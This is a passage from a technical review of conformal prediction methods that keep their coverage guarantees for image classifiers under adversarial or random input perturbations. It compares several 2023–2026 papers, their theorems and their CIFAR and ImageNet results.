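An attacker who knew the draw could search for such a point by running an ordinary attack on the network at x + δ. The higher threshold might stop some of these attacks, but the proof would no longer apply. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that fixed noise allows the adversary to break coverage. As in RSCP+, the defender therefore has to draw fresh, unpredictable noise after each input arrives. The attacker may know everything else, including the clean input, the calibration noise and the threshold, because the proof holds these fixed before applying the smoothing bound.

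Secret noise doesn't help much against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If the attack lowers p to 0.8, about one submission in five gets a set that misses the true label. BinCP's sets vary less between submissions because each is computed from many noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared RCP1 with BinCP on CIFAR10, using 150 copies for BinCP, and list the larger variation in RCP1's sets as its limitation.

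### Covering most perturbations

Two years earlier, Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, had proposed a weaker guarantee. The true label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α when the perturbation is random, with a known distribution on the ball. Their method uses two quantiles, at levels whose product is 1 − α. For 90% coverage these could be 94.7% and 95%:

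1. For each calibration example, draw m random perturbations and compute the true label's score at each perturbed input. Keep the 94.7% quantile of these m scores.
2. Use the 95% quantile of the n resulting values as the threshold.
3. At test time, compare ordinary scores with this threshold.

A new example's quantile has a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold. If it is, the set contains the true label under at least 94.7% of perturbations. Multiplying the two gives 90% coverage.

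A simpler method is enough for average coverage alone. Perturbing each calibration input once at random makes the calibration scores exchangeable with the perturbed test score, as in RCP1 without the stricter level. Using two quantiles adds a guarantee that most inputs individually withstand most perturbations, but the theorem assumes the quantiles are exact. Ghosh and colleagues show that the error from estimating them shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so their guarantee is approximate with finite samples, while the simpler method's is exact.

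A second theorem lets the test perturbations follow a different distribution from the calibration ones and raises the first level by d to compensate. The paper defines d as the largest gap between the two densities at any single point, but the guarantee holds only if d bounds the difference in the probability of any event. For example, the densities of uniform distributions on [−10, 0] and [0, 10] differ by at most 0.1 at every point, yet the two distributions almost never produce the same perturbation.

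In tests with 128 random perturbations per image, the prediction sets on CIFAR100 and ImageNet contained about 20 fewer labels than those of RSCP. With the APS score, RSCP's sets averaged 30 labels on CIFAR100 and 60 on ImageNet. The networks had ordinary training, which puts RSCP at a disadvantage because it has to classify noisy images. The experiments also seem to depart from the theorem, because they used 90% as the first level. For a 90% target, the second level would then have to be 100%, which makes every set trivial.

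The main objection is that attackers don't choose perturbations at random. On a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, a random perturbation of length 0.125 typically moves the image only about 0.002 in the direction that most raises the true label's score, while an attacker can move it the full 0.125. Setting the first level to 100% would in theory give the exact maximum over the ball, but a random sample would almost never come close to it. The guarantee therefore suits sensor noise or similar disturbances with a known distribution, not deliberate attacks.

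### Recalibrating against known attacks

Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, consider only a listed set of deliberate attacks, which might include projected gradient descent (PGD) with 100 steps, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a few others, each with fixed settings. The defender runs every listed attack on every calibration image, keeps the true label's highest score for each image, and sets the threshold from these scores. Prediction then takes no extra time.

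This is calibration-time bounding, except that the few points the listed attacks reach replace the perturbation ball. The same proof applies, and the guarantee holds against an attacker who picks the most damaging listed attack for each image.

Carlevaro and colleagues argue that this threat model is more realistic than the full ball. Finding the worst point in a ball is NP-hard, so real attackers use heuristics that reach only part of the ball. A verifier's bounds also cover perturbations that nobody could find in practice, which enlarges the prediction sets. They add that guarantees over the full ball are unfalsifiable, while a guarantee against listed attacks can be tested. If somebody discovers a new attack, adding it to the list and recalibrating repairs the guarantee.

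The charge of unfalsifiability is weak, because any attack inside the ball that pushed average coverage below 1 − α would refute a guarantee for the whole ball. The point about set size is stronger, but the large sets in the verifier experiments probably came mainly from loose bounds, which better algorithms could tighten without shrinking the ball.

The more serious problem is that the guarantee doesn't cover unlisted attacks, and a new attack can be as simple as PGD with more steps or a different loss. On an ordinary CIFAR10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the sets averaged 6.0 labels when the list contained only FGSM and 9.3 when it contained only PGD, so a defender who had listed only FGSM would probably lose coverage under a PGD attack. Massena and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring certified methods, noting that more sophisticated attacks have broken popular defences. Carlevaro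 and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't protect against an attack before the defender knows of it.

In a repeat of the experiment by Jeary and colleagues, the recalibrated sets were smaller than those of ordinary conformal prediction, with 4.2 labels instead of 7.8 on CIFAR100 and 12.3 instead of 35.9 on TinyImageNet. Recalibration can't shrink the sets if the network, score and inputs stay the same, because keeping the highest score over clean and attacked inputs can only raise the threshold. Something else must have differed between the runs, so these sizes aren't evidence that the protection doesn't require larger sets.

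The tests on larger networks are more informative. The CIFAR10 sets averaged 1.9 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a network trained to resist attacks and a list of five attacks. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the sets averaged 8.4 labels with a robust transformer but included all 1,000 with an ordinary ResNet-50. These radii are far larger than those in the verifier experiments, but the guarantee covers only the listed attacks.

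### Shifts in the scores

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack as a change in the distribution of test data, with a local and a global part. The local part can move every example by up to ε, and it is the only part the perturbation ball covers. The global part can replace a fraction ρ of the examples with anything, and could represent a faulty camera that ruins one image in fifty.

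Suppose that moving an example by ε changes its score by at most kε. The threshold is then

(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the clean scores) + kε.

For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the threshold is kε above the 92% quantile of the clean scores. The proof pairs each shifted example with a clean one. The clean score exceeds the 92% quantile with probability at most 8%, and the global part replaces the example with probability at most 2%. If neither happens, the shifted score is at most kε above the quantile, so coverage is at least 90%. With finitely many calibration scores, the quantile also needs a small correction. Aolaritei and colleagues show that no lower threshold protects against every such shift. If ρ reaches α, no finite threshold is enough.

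The formula needs a value for k, the Lipschitz constant of the score, but the theory doesn't supply one. Aolaritei and colleagues assume that k exists and then omit it from their notation, so ε becomes the largest change in the score instead of in the input. They write that k exists whenever the score is continuous and the data lie in a closed, bounded region, but this isn't quite right, since the square root function on [0, 1] is continuous but infinitely steep at 0. For a ReLU network k is finite, but the available bounds on it are often too loose to use.

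The user therefore still needs one of the earlier methods to protect against a given change in the input. A 1-Lipschitz network provides k by construction, and RSCP's smoothed and transformed score has k = 1/σ. With ρ = 0, the threshold is then the same as in those methods. The user could instead state the largest score change without k, but would have to guess how far an attacker can move the scores.

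The new part of the formula is ρ, and Massena and colleagues say this is how the framework complements earlier methods. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, uses the same formula and describes the added term as the largest score change that a local perturbation can cause.

### Cheap certificates for single predictions

In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the idea behind RCP1 to certificates for single predictions instead of prediction sets. An ordinary certificate accepts an input only if no perturbation within ε can change the predicted label. Checking this with randomized smoothing takes about 2,000 network runs per image. The paper replaces this check with a proxy, a test that takes little computation, such as whether the highest class probability on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a cutoff λ.

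They choose λ by conformal risk control on clean images, which need no labels. The loss counts false approvals, in which the proxy accepts an input although the perturbation has changed its predicted label. The standard version runs the compute-heavy certificate only on the calibration images, to find out which approvals are safe. As in RCP1, calibrating at a stricter level protects against attacks. The single-sample rule calibrates at about 2.7% for a tolerance of 5%, with ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

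The table gives results for a ResNet on ImageNet with these settings. Choosing the label takes another 50 runs in every row.

| Method | Images certified | Runs to certify, per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | for each input |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 1 | on average |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 779 | on average |

The combined method certifies more images than smoothing because it accepts an image that passes either test. The proxy reduces the total number of runs, including those that choose the label, from 2,000 to 51, so the whole prediction takes about 39 times less computation, not 1,950 times less.

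The reported error rate was 2.3%, below the permitted 5%. But that 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be false without violating the guarantee.

An average guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs are typical of the calibration data. An attacker who can choose the images could pick only those on which the proxy fails. An ordinary smoothing certificate would still hold for each of those images, apart from its small sampling error.
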